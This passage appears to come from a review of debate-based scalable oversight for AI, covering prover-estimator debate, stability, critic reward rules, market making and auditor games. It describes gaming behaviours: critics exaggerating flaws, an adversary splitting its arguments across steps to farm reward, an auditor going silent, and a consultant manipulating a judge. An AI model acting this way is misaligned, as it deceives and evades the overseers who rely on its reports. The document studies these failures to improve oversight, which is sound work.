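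Obfuscation also makes harmless flaws harder to dismiss. A critic that knows an answer is wrong but cannot find the reason may attack whatever flaw it can demonstrate. This can lead to case (d), where the judge hears the same objection as in case (b) but the answer is wrong. Letting the critic win with this objection gives some protection against long wrong arguments, but it also defeats long correct ones that contain a slip.

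*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats obfuscated arguments as the main way such a protocol could fail. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a formal remedy in which the critic estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. But in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models this way and found that the models did not learn to reason truthfully.

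## Weighing a flaw by how much the conclusion depends on it

A false step damages some arguments much more than others. Suppose a conclusion rests on 100 subclaims, each scored 1 if true and 0 if false. One false subclaim lowers the conclusion's score from 1 to 0.99 if that score is the average of the subclaims' scores, but to 0 if the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true. A judge who knows how the subclaims combine can therefore partly estimate how much a flaw matters without redoing the whole argument. Three formal protocols published since 2023 use this dependence in different ways.

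### Doubly-efficient debate

The proofs for the 2018 version of debate assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it needs to solve the problem. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The generator writes out every step of its work.
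2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. The generator loses if the step is wrong and wins if it is right.

The player on the side of the truth can always win this game, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. As in the 2018 version, though, the generator is guaranteed to win only if it gets every step right, so it loses in cases (b) and (c) of the prime-counting example even though its answer is right.

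Another version allows for judgements that vary from person to person. For each judgement in its work, the generator states how likely people are to say yes. The critic can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then polls people about that step. The generator loses if its stated probability differs from the poll result by more than a set tolerance.

The proof sets the tolerance at about 1/(600K), where K measures how much small changes in human judgement can affect the final answer. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability changes by less than Kδ. For an average of 100 judgements, K is about 1 and the tolerance is about 1/600. For a conclusion that needs all 100, K is about 100 and the tolerance is about 1/60,000. Even with K = 1, a single check would take about 20 million human judgements, so a practical version would need much looser settings.

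This tolerance is the same for every step, no matter how little the answer depends on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The generator leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the critic objects and only half the people polled find such a flaw, the generator loses, even if including the study would hardly change the result.

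The generator also has to write out an argument that people could check in full, which may be impractical for a very large task.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic estimates probabilities instead of choosing a step to attack. The generator first answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states how likely "yes" is to be right. Each round then goes as follows:

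1. The generator says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The critic assigns probabilities to the subclaims. It can also assign them to combinations, such as exactly one subclaim being false.
3. A random draw from these probabilities determines which subclaims to treat as true, and an agreed rule works out whether the claim then holds.
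4. If the result is 1 (the claim holds) or 0 (it does not), the generator gains or loses the difference between that number and the critic's earlier probability, depending on whether it named the right direction. The critic gets the opposite amount.
5. The generator picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random draw.

The stakes rise each round by a factor of ρ, which the designer sets. The generator also gets a small reward at the start if a draw from the critic's opening probability matches its answer.

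A false subclaim hurts the generator only to the extent that it makes the conclusion less likely. The critic cannot force a debate about a harmless one, because the generator chooses where the debate goes next. In case (b), the generator would never need to debate its reason for leaving out 9.

#### The stability assumption

An honest generator is sure to do well only if its argument is stable. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims. Suppose someone replaces them with random answers z′, each of which has at most probability ε of being wrong. The errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable at that step if, for every ε and every such choice of errors,

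P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

This must hold at every step that the debate might reach. The generator must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly itself.

If a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, making a randomly chosen one false always changes the conclusion. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability only 0.01, so ρ has to be 1/0.01, or 100. If the conclusion needs only 60 of the 100 to be true, at least 41 have to be false to change it. Picking 41 at random makes each wrong with probability 0.41, so ρ is 1/0.41, or about 2.4.

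A stable argument can still contain a decisive flaw. If the conclusion depends on only one subclaim, ρ is 1, because the critic knows where to look. Stability rules out arguments in which a decisive flaw could be in any of many places.

The definition above comes from the July 2026 version of the paper. An earlier version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error.

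#### A round with a flaw nobody can find

Suppose the generator defends a false claim by breaking it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither player knows which. The critic gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, because exactly one of them is false. These estimates are consistent, so the generator gains nothing from comparing them.

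In the last round, the generator picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten, the judge finds the subclaim true and the generator gains 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The critic can therefore keep the generator's average gain at zero just by saying that there is an error somewhere, which it could not do under the earlier rules.

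Now suppose all ten subclaims are true and the critic gives the same estimates anyway. The generator gains 0.1 whichever subclaim it picks. If the designer has set ρ to 2, the generator would have gained 1/ρ² = 0.25 against an honest critic, so the critic does better by casting doubt on a sound argument. If ρ is 10, the value this argument needs, the generator would have gained only 0.01 against an honest critic, so the critic has no reason to cast doubt.

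A designer could therefore set ρ high to protect fragile arguments, but this makes the reward for honesty very small. With d levels of subclaims, the guaranteed reward for an honest generator with a stable argument is 1/ρ^(d+1). For ten levels, that is about 0.0005 if ρ is 2 and one in 100 billion if ρ is 10.

#### What the proof guarantees

For any generator strategy, some critic can limit the generator's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the generator answers correctly. This holds even for unstable arguments, so instability can make the generator lose a right answer but does not let it benefit from wrong ones. However, the guarantee applies to the average over many questions, and the critic's strategy depends on the generator's.

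The critic may also be hard to obtain. In the proof, the computation it requires includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the critic, so it shows that a suitable critic exists, but one would still have to be found through training.

### Letting the critic reject a fragile argument

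Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The generator again breaks its claim into subclaims, but it also has to say whether each one is true. The game then goes as follows:

1. If the generator's answers to the subclaims don't support its claim under the agreed rule, it loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, the generator loses.
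3. Otherwise, the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the game repeats with that subclaim as the claim.
4. At the last level, a human judge checks the generator's answer. The generator wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong.

To measure sensitivity, the critic gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight, so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable in prover-estimator debate. The critic then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

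#### A worked round

Li and colleagues consider a claim that most published papers support some statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, the limit ρ is 4, and the judge checks whichever paper the critic picks. If the generator reports that 66 papers support the assumption, at least 17 of those reports must be wrong for the majority to disappear. The critic gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 3.9.

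| Papers the generator reports as supporting | Papers that really do | Is there a majority? | Sensitivity | Chance that the generator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 66 | Yes | 3.9 | 0% |
| 66 | 61 | Yes | 3.9 | 8% |
| 66 | 49 | No | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 | 50 | Yes | 50 | 100% |

The generator is less likely to lose in the second row, where it misreported five papers but its conclusion is right, than in the third row, where it made enough errors to overturn the conclusion. In the last row, every report is right, but the generator loses because a single wrong report would have changed the result.

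Repeating the game catches more wrong conclusions, but it also rejects more true conclusions that contain harmless flaws. If the judge rejects a conclusion after a single loss in 16 runs, it rejects the false conclusion in the third row about 99% of the time and the true one in the second row about 72% of the time. Even one misreported paper would lead to rejection about 22% of the time. The guarantee for the generator applies only if it answers every subclaim correctly.

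The judge could instead look at how often the generator loses, and reject only if the rate is close to 26% or higher. That would protect the generator in the second row. But a generator that misreported 16 papers would lose 24% of runs even though its conclusion was still right, and 24% is hard to distinguish from 26%.

The prime-counting example is less favourable. Suppose the subclaims state whether each number from 1 to 20 is prime. Changing any one of them changes the total, so the sensitivity is 20. With a limit of 4, even a generator with a flawless list loses. With a limit of 20, the critic is equally likely to pick any number. The generator in case (a), which wrongly counts 9 as prime and so gets the wrong total, then loses 1 time in 20. In case (c), it also omits 13, so its total is right but it loses 2 times in 20. Sensitivity measures how easily a decisive error could go unnoticed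 among the subclaims, and does not account for errors that cancel.

#### What the new guarantees add

In prover-estimator debate, a generator could do well with wrong answers on some questions as long as it did badly enough on others. Li and colleagues prove their result for each question separately. A generator whose answer is wrong loses a d-level game with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever it does.

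Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each player does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does. The critic only needs to understand how the argument fits together, so it doesn't have to know which subclaim is false or adapt to a particular generator. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they did not train any models.

They also show that the number of human judgements used is close to the minimum. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the basic claims are all distinct, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgements. This assumes the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions.

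Some stable problems may not need a critic. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI prove its result to the judge. One version of their method requires that the result stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it. Li and colleagues show that this condition implies low sensitivity. Their own protocol covers cases where some judgements matter more than others, provided the critic samples the more important ones more often.

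### Which arguments are stable

Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence can best withstand a flaw in one of them. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the aim as an argument in which someone who is 90% sure of each subclaim should be, say, 95% sure of the conclusion.

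Long proofs are the clearest counterexample. Barnes pointed out in the comments on that post that the original definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but this does not help much. Suppose a generator splits a 1,024-step proof in half and keeps halving the pieces for ten levels. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, because both halves must be right. But a critic following the procedure of Li and colleagues would find a single wrong step only once in 2^10 = 1,024 games, which is no better than picking a step at random.

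By comparison, five levels of two-thirds majorities, each over 99 subclaims, would cover about 9.5 billion basic claims. With ρ = 4 at each level, the critic would catch a false conclusion at least once in 4^5 = 1,024 games.

Many other kinds of work fall between these extremes. A legal case may rest on several independent witnesses. A contract can depend on one comma, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A program can fail because of one bad line, but the generator may be able to support it with many overlapping tests, so that no single test is crucial.

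A generator can also make its conclusion more stable by claiming less. "There are exactly 8 primes up to 20" has a sensitivity of 20. "No more than half the numbers up to 20 are prime" has a sensitivity of 4, because three of the twelve numbers listed as not prime would have to be prime for it to be false. The weaker claim would pass a limit of 4, but it doesn't answer the original question.

The evidence must also be as independent as it looks. Brown-Cohen and Irving originally showed that a generator could make an argument stable by taking majority votes over enough independent pieces of evidence. An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, describes a case where all the pieces share a hidden flaw. Each piece looks reliable when checked alone, but they fail together, so adding more doesn't make the majority safer. The corrected definition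 allows for correlated errors but gives a weaker guarantee. When all the evidence points the same way, a majority vote can still be wrong up to about twice as often as each piece.

Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she did not think the new protocol, prover-estimator debate, solved the examples of obfuscated arguments that she and Christiano had given. She thought a better protocol would accept a long proof if the debaters understood it well enough to know where any flaw would be, and reject an argument whose flaw they could not locate. Prover-estimator debate treats both kinds of argument as unstable.

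*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes separating formal from informal reasoning. The generator would prove its mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate for the rest. This would remove the need for stability in the formal parts but would not help with a long informal argument that nobody can translate into Lean.

### An attempt to train the players

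Guan and Hou tested whether language models could learn prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Separate copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 served as the generator and the critic. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates for each claim. After every round, the critic trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). The generator trained by reinforcement learning every fifth round, with rewards for exposing the critic's bad estimates and for reaching correct final answers.

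Neither player clearly improved. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The generator's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn, with generator rewards close to zero.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the generator's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and its next subclaim had little to do with the first. The critic gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage. When the subclaims don't bear on the conclusion, the argument isn't stable in any useful sense.

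Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment cannot show this. The generator was updated once every five rounds, so it had at most about 20 updates in the main run. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou also trained the critic on the judge's answers to individual subclaims, whereas the original protocol rewards the critic only through the game. They did not test obfuscated arguments or report the accuracy of the final answers. The result is better evidence that small models struggle to take part in the game than that the game's incentives are wrong.

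### Stability in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer could argue that an AI research agent inside a company is safe. They do not think that current methods can support a strong argument of this kind. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to the best strategy in the debate game.
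- A system that plays this way makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The claim about mistakes relies on prover-estimator debate to stop the system from winning with obfuscated arguments, so it also relies on stability. Buhl and colleagues argue that instability is not directly a safety problem, because it would lead the protocol to give no answer rather than a false one. They concede that the protocol would be of little use if this happened with many important questions.

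The sketch was written before the correction to the stability definition. The corrected theorem still protects against false answers when an argument is unstable. During training, however, a right answer with an unstable argument may earn barely more reward than a wrong answer, so the system may learn little about which one to give.

How serious this drawback is depends on how much AI research can rest on stable arguments. One of the example tasks is to choose a rule for storing context in a system that lets an AI use a computer. Buhl and colleagues expect tasks like this to take a person 5 to 15 days. Many separate experiments could provide stable support for one rule, but if they all use the same code, a bug in any line could overturn the result.

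## Choosing how to reward the critic

In debate, the verdict on the answer also determines the critic's reward, but a designer can separate the two. In case (b) of the prime-counting example, a judge could accept the answer 8 and still give the critic some reward for noticing that 9 is not even. Six reward rules cover most of what researchers have proposed or tried. In the formulas, v is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if the judge rejects it.

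- Constant-sum reward: the critic gets 1 − v and the generator gets v.
- Flaw-count reward: the critic gets k, the number of its reported flaws that the judge confirms as real.
- Stance reward: the critic says whether the answer is right (s = 1) or wrong (s = 0). It gets 1 if s = v and 0 otherwise.
- Belief reward: the critic gets |p₁ − p₀|, where p₀ and p₁ are the judge's probabilities that the answer is right before and after the exchange.
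- Revision reward: the generator revises its work after reading the critique, and the critic gets a₁ − a₀. Here a₀ is 1 if the original answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a₁ is the same for the revised answer.
- Severity reward: the critic gets w − cf, where w is the severity of the flaw the judge confirms, f is the number of false alarms and c is the charge for each.

The table shows the critic's reward for reporting the flaw in each case. The number before the slash is the reward if the judge decides everything correctly. The number after it is the reward if the judge correctly checks whether the reported flaw is real, but rejects the answer whenever the flaw is real. The critic says the answer is wrong, except in the row where it agrees with the answer.

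| Rule | (a) Decisive | (b) Repairable | (c) Argument-breaking | (d) Harmless, but answer wrong | (e) Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-sum | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Flaw count | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Stance, critic disagrees | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Stance, critic agrees | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Belief | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
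| Revision | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | −1 / −1 |
| Severity | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 1 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.1 / 1 | −0.5 / −0.5 |

These figures rest on a few more assumptions. The judge starts out 70% confident in the answer and ends up certain. The generator corrects whatever step the critic attacked, even if nothing was wrong with it, and changes nothing else. Severity is 1 for a decisive flaw, 0.5 for an argument-breaking one and 0.1 for anything smaller, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 0.5.

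If the judge decides correctly, the rules differ most in cases (c) and (d). In case (c), the critic truthfully reports that 9 is not prime, but it loses 1 under the revision rule because the generator deletes 9 and ends up with 7. In case (d), the critic gets the full reward under the constant-sum rule for its remark about 9. Under the severity rule it gets only 0.1, so it has a reason to keep looking for the missing 19.

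Most of these differences disappear with the other judge. Under every rule, a critic that says the answer is wrong earns as much in cases (b), (c) and (d) as it does for a decisive flaw, so changing the critic's reward can't make up for a judge who is wrong about which flaws matter.

### When the critic has found only a repairable flaw

Suppose the critic in case (b) has searched the whole argument and found only that 9 is not even. It can report the flaw as minor, exaggerate its importance, stay silent, or concede that the answer is right.

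Irving and colleagues made debate a zero-sum game, so it follows the constant-sum rule. Under this rule, when the answer is right, the critic gains only if the judge rejects it. The critic earns nothing by staying silent or conceding, so it is better off exaggerating a flaw even if there is only a 5% chance that the judge will believe it.

Under the flaw-count rule, the critic should report the flaw and has no need to exaggerate it. But it has a reason to report every other slip it finds and to describe one mistake as several. The judge then has to spend time checking them all.

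The stance rule allows the generator and critic to win together, as do the instructions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The critic should concede that the answer is right. Whether it should also mention the minor flaw depends on the judge. If the judge rejects one right answer in ten after hearing about a minor flaw, a critic that mentions it earns 0.9 on average instead of 1. A designer could add a bonus for each confirmed minor flaw, but the bonus would have to exceed 0.1 for the critic to gain by mentioning it. Ten minor flaws would then be worth more than a correct stance, so the designer would also need to cap the number of bonuses.

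Another weakness of the stance rule is that it rewards a critic for agreeing with everything. If 70% of answers are right, such a critic earns 0.7 on average without reading any of them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no demands more of the critic, but only some reward formulas encourage it to report its uncertainty. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in images with text, has the critic give each answer a score s. One part of the critic's reward is s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. A critic that thinks the answer is right with probability q therefore expects (1 − s)(1 − 2q) from this part. It does best by giving the highest possible score whenever q is above one half and the lowest whenever q is below, even if it is unsure. A penalty based on squared error would give it a reason to report q itself.

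The severity rule gives the critic the best reason to report a minor flaw as minor. It also discourages weak guesses. A critic that thinks a flaw is real with probability t gains by reporting it only if t is greater than c/(w + c). With the numbers in the table, it should report a suspected decisive flaw if it is more than 33% sure, but a suspected repairable flaw only if it is more than 83% sure.

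However, this formula doesn't penalize critics for overstating severity, which might sway the judge. A designer would need to add a penalty for that. Shao and colleagues similarly penalized verifiers whose score for a proof was not justified by the issues they reported.

### Paying for a change of belief

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed rewarding a critic for changing a prediction of what a person will end up believing. The procedure for a yes-or-no question is:

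1. One model, M, predicts the probability that the person will say yes at the end of the exchange.
2. Another model, Adv, writes something intended to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
3. M reads what Adv wrote and makes a new prediction. The two models repeat the process until the predictions stop changing.

Adv's reward at step t is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the change in M's prediction. M's reward depends on how well it predicted the person's final belief. After training, the developer keeps M and discards Adv.

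Hubinger compares Adv to a trader in a betting market who can influence the event being bet on. If the price stays stable while such traders are active, presumably none of them has a way to move it. Similarly, if M's prediction is stable, Adv has no argument left that would change the person's mind.

M predicts the person's final belief, which gives a right answer some protection against exaggerated flaws. Suppose Adv argues that the count of 8 must be wrong because 9 is not even. The person may briefly doubt the answer, but M's prediction should account for a later message explaining that 9 is 3 times 3. The prediction then hardly changes, and Adv gets almost no reward. Adv also gets almost no reward for reporting the flaw as minor, so it has little reason to mention it. The protection fails if nobody can convincingly explain how to fix the flaw. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find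 false arguments more convincing than true ones, which is also a problem for debate.

Adv must also care only about its reward for the current step. If M's predictions follow the person's passing opinions, an Adv that plans ahead can first present the slip as fatal, moving the prediction from 70% to 20%, and then reveal the repair, moving it to 90%. Its total reward is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, compared with 0.2 if it says at once that the slip is harmless. Hubinger notes that Christiano gave up on a similar scheme by Katja Grace because a liar could gain more reward by splitting its information into small pieces. Hubinger thinks it may be feasible to check that a model does not plan across steps, but nobody had tested this.

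A commenter also objected that the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, whereas a debate judge only has to compare two claims. If the person can add only two numbers at a time, summing 1,024 numbers would take about 1,000 messages in market making but only about 10 in debate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) nonetheless proposes market making for groups of language models, which act as traders and adjust a shared probability as they add evidence.

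### Paying for a better revision

Researchers who train critics for practical use often reward them based on the generator's next output, so no one has to grade the critique itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program, a generator rewrites it, and the researchers run the new version to see whether it works.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three such rewards on grade-school mathematics problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

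- 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong;
- the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original;
- 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

With either of the rewards based on plain correctness, the critic became too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The two rewards had similar effects, as expected, because for any given original answer they differ only by a constant and therefore favour the same critiques. With the reward that gives five times as much credit for a correction, the critic fixed more wrong answers but kept putting right ones at risk.

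Suppose, for example, that the critic thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, and that urging a change would fix a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoil a right one 30% of the time. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, leaving the answer alone earns 0.70 on average and urging a change earns 0.58. With the reward that favours corrections, leaving it alone earns 0.14 and urging a change earns about 0.19.

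Xi and colleagues found that each of the three rewards improved the critic's judgement of right answers at the expense of wrong ones, or the reverse. They therefore trained the critic in two stages, first rewarding it only for judging correctly whether the original answer was right, then rewarding it for the correctness of the revision while keeping some reward for that judgement. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of about 9% on tasks like those in training and 6% on others. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for accurate judgement and useful feedback.

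None of this gives the critic much reason to mention a repairable flaw. The answer is 8 with or without the remark that 9 is not even, and the remark might prompt the generator to change something that was right. *ProCrit* treats feedback that produces no visible improvement as neutral. This avoids rewarding nitpicks, but it also lets bad reasons stay in an argument as long as the answer is right.

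The generator also needs suitable rewards, because a critic's report does harm only if the generator overreacts to it. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to revise scientific answers after supportive, neutral or hostile criticism. Its reward distinguishes between abandoning a right answer for a wrong one and being wrong all along. A generator trained this way should be less likely to drop 17 from its list in case (e).

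*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks, such as creative writing, that have no right answer to check. A judge model reads the original text, the critique and the revision, then gives a single score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. A critic could earn some reward under this scheme for correcting a bad reason in a sound argument, though less than for correcting a serious fault.

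An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score helped more than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. It also beat critics trained only on the quality of the critique or only on the quality of the revision. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that larger critics write critiques that look better but lead to hardly any more improvement on average. When they trained the critic and the generator in alternation, the generator's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.33 to 76.72. The training signal still depended on a model's judgment, though, so a critic and generator could learn to make changes that merely look like improvements.

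### Which rules need the right answer

The revision rewards in *Critique-RL* need known answers, and those for code need reliable tests. Stance rewards also need known answers when they compare the critic's stance with the truth, as they do in *Critique-RL* and *ProCrit*. Researchers can use these rewards to train a critic on solved problems and hope that its skill carries over to unsolved ones. But they can't compute the rewards for a question whose answer nobody knows, which is where a supervisor needs help most.

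A designer can replace the known answer with the judge's verdict, as in the formulas above, but the critic then gains by agreeing with the judge's mistakes. Constant-sum and belief rewards always have this problem, since they depend only on what the judge thinks. Counting real flaws requires the least knowledge from the judge, who only has to confirm each one. The severity rule requires more, because a judge can seldom tell a decisive flaw from an argument-breaking one without knowing the right answer.

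### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

A critic that loses reward for false alarms has less and less reason to speak as the generator improves. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study this with a model from the economics of law enforcement. A solver answers a question or abstains, and an auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. The auditor gains r_catch for catching a wrong answer, loses r_fp for challenging a right one, and pays r_audit for every audit. If the solver is right with probability p and the auditor cannot tell in advance which answers are wrong, auditing pays only when

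p < (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

With values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the auditor should stop once the solver is right more than 60% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a solver and an auditor, both copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on programming problems. The auditor's job was to write a test that a faulty program would fail. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver improved, but midway through training the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time and the solver's remaining errors went unnoticed.

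For questions without an answer key, they propose adding a judge and random review:

1. The solver submits an answer or abstains.
2. The auditor flags the answer as wrong or lets it pass.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged one with probability ρ. Neither model knows in advance which unflagged answers the judge will review.
4. The rewards depend only on the flag and the judge's verdict.

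If the judge rejects an unflagged answer, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, the random review rate ρ is 10%, and a miss costs the auditor 5 points. An auditor that never flags anything then loses an average of 0.05 points per answer if the judge recognises every error. Without random review, it would lose nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against recording unreviewed answers as correct. An estimate of the system's overall performance has to count each reviewed but unflagged answer 1/ρ times, which is ten times in this example.

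An auditor that has found only a repairable flaw should let the answer pass if the judge decides correctly. The auditor can only flag the answer or not, so it can't report the flaw as minor. If the judge instead rejects answers for any real flaw, the auditor should flag the answer, and it may even lose reward for ignoring a harmless slip that the judge later notices.

Such a judge can also remove the solver's incentive to be right. Let q_M and q_A be the chances that the judge reviews a wrong answer and a right one, and let κ_tp and κ_fp be the chances that it then rejects each. Wrong answers are more likely than right ones to lose reward only if q_M κ_tp > q_A κ_fp. Suppose the auditor flags harmless slips so often that the judge reviews 90% of right answers but only 50% of wrong ones. If the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones it reviews, a wrong answer loses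 reward 40% of the time and a right one 45% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a controller that periodically switched between eight sets of rewards, depending on how well the solver and auditor were doing on separate problems. Their experiments did not include the judge or random review. With the controller, the share of attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from about 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On a newer set of programming problems, the share was 57% with the controller and 84% with a simple fixed reward, but the solver abstained much more often with the controller and solved fewer of those problems. Each method had only one training run, and the controller relied on tests that showed which programs worked.

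### Testing whether a protocol favours the truth

A designer can check whether a protocol favours honest argument before training anything with it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure called the agent score difference. They have a model argue for the right answer to a question and, separately, for a wrong one. If p_true and p_false are the probabilities that the judge gives to the answer the model argued for in each case, then

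agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false.

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. A positive difference means the agent does better by arguing for the truth.

Most debate experiments measure the judge's accuracy instead, which can be misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the agent says. The judge would be very accurate with today's mostly truthful models, even though the protocol provides no oversight. The agent score difference would be 0, because the agent would score as well by lying as by telling the truth.

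An average over many questions could still hide those where a harmless flaw leads the judge to doubt a right answer. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent is on. If the judge gives a cleanly argued right answer a probability of 90%, the difference is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a harmless slip lowers that probability to 40%, the difference is log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, and the agent does better by arguing for the wrong answer. If one question in five were like the second case and the rest like the first, the average would still be about 1.7. Researchers could calculate the measure separately for right answers with flawed arguments, using collections such as the one Recchia and colleagues assembled.

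Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than a judge working alone, apparently because the consultant could manipulate the judge in conversation. This was a small demonstration on easy questions. The measure also requires questions with known answers and models that can realistically imitate both an honest and a dishonest agent.

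### Letting the two sides agree

If opposed rewards tempt a critic to inflate flaws, a designer might remove the opposition. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a cooperative method modelled on mediation. In the cooperative method, two models that had given different answers looked for the point their disagreement depended on. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's, and they continued until they agreed or reached five turns. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer throughout.

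The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The figures are averages over two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Method | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two models arguing independently | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better model of each pair, without a judge | 64.6% |

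Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution beat it in 10 of the 12 combinations, but did slightly worse than trusting the better model. A supervisor may not know which model is better.

The gains also varied with the model pair and the judge. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but by only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When Jiang and colleagues tried judges of different strengths with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution, while the stronger ones did about 3 points better with debate.

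The cooperative format handles case (b) easily. A critic that also counts 8 primes can correct the reason for leaving out 9 without disputing the answer. But the format requires a critic that can produce its own answer.

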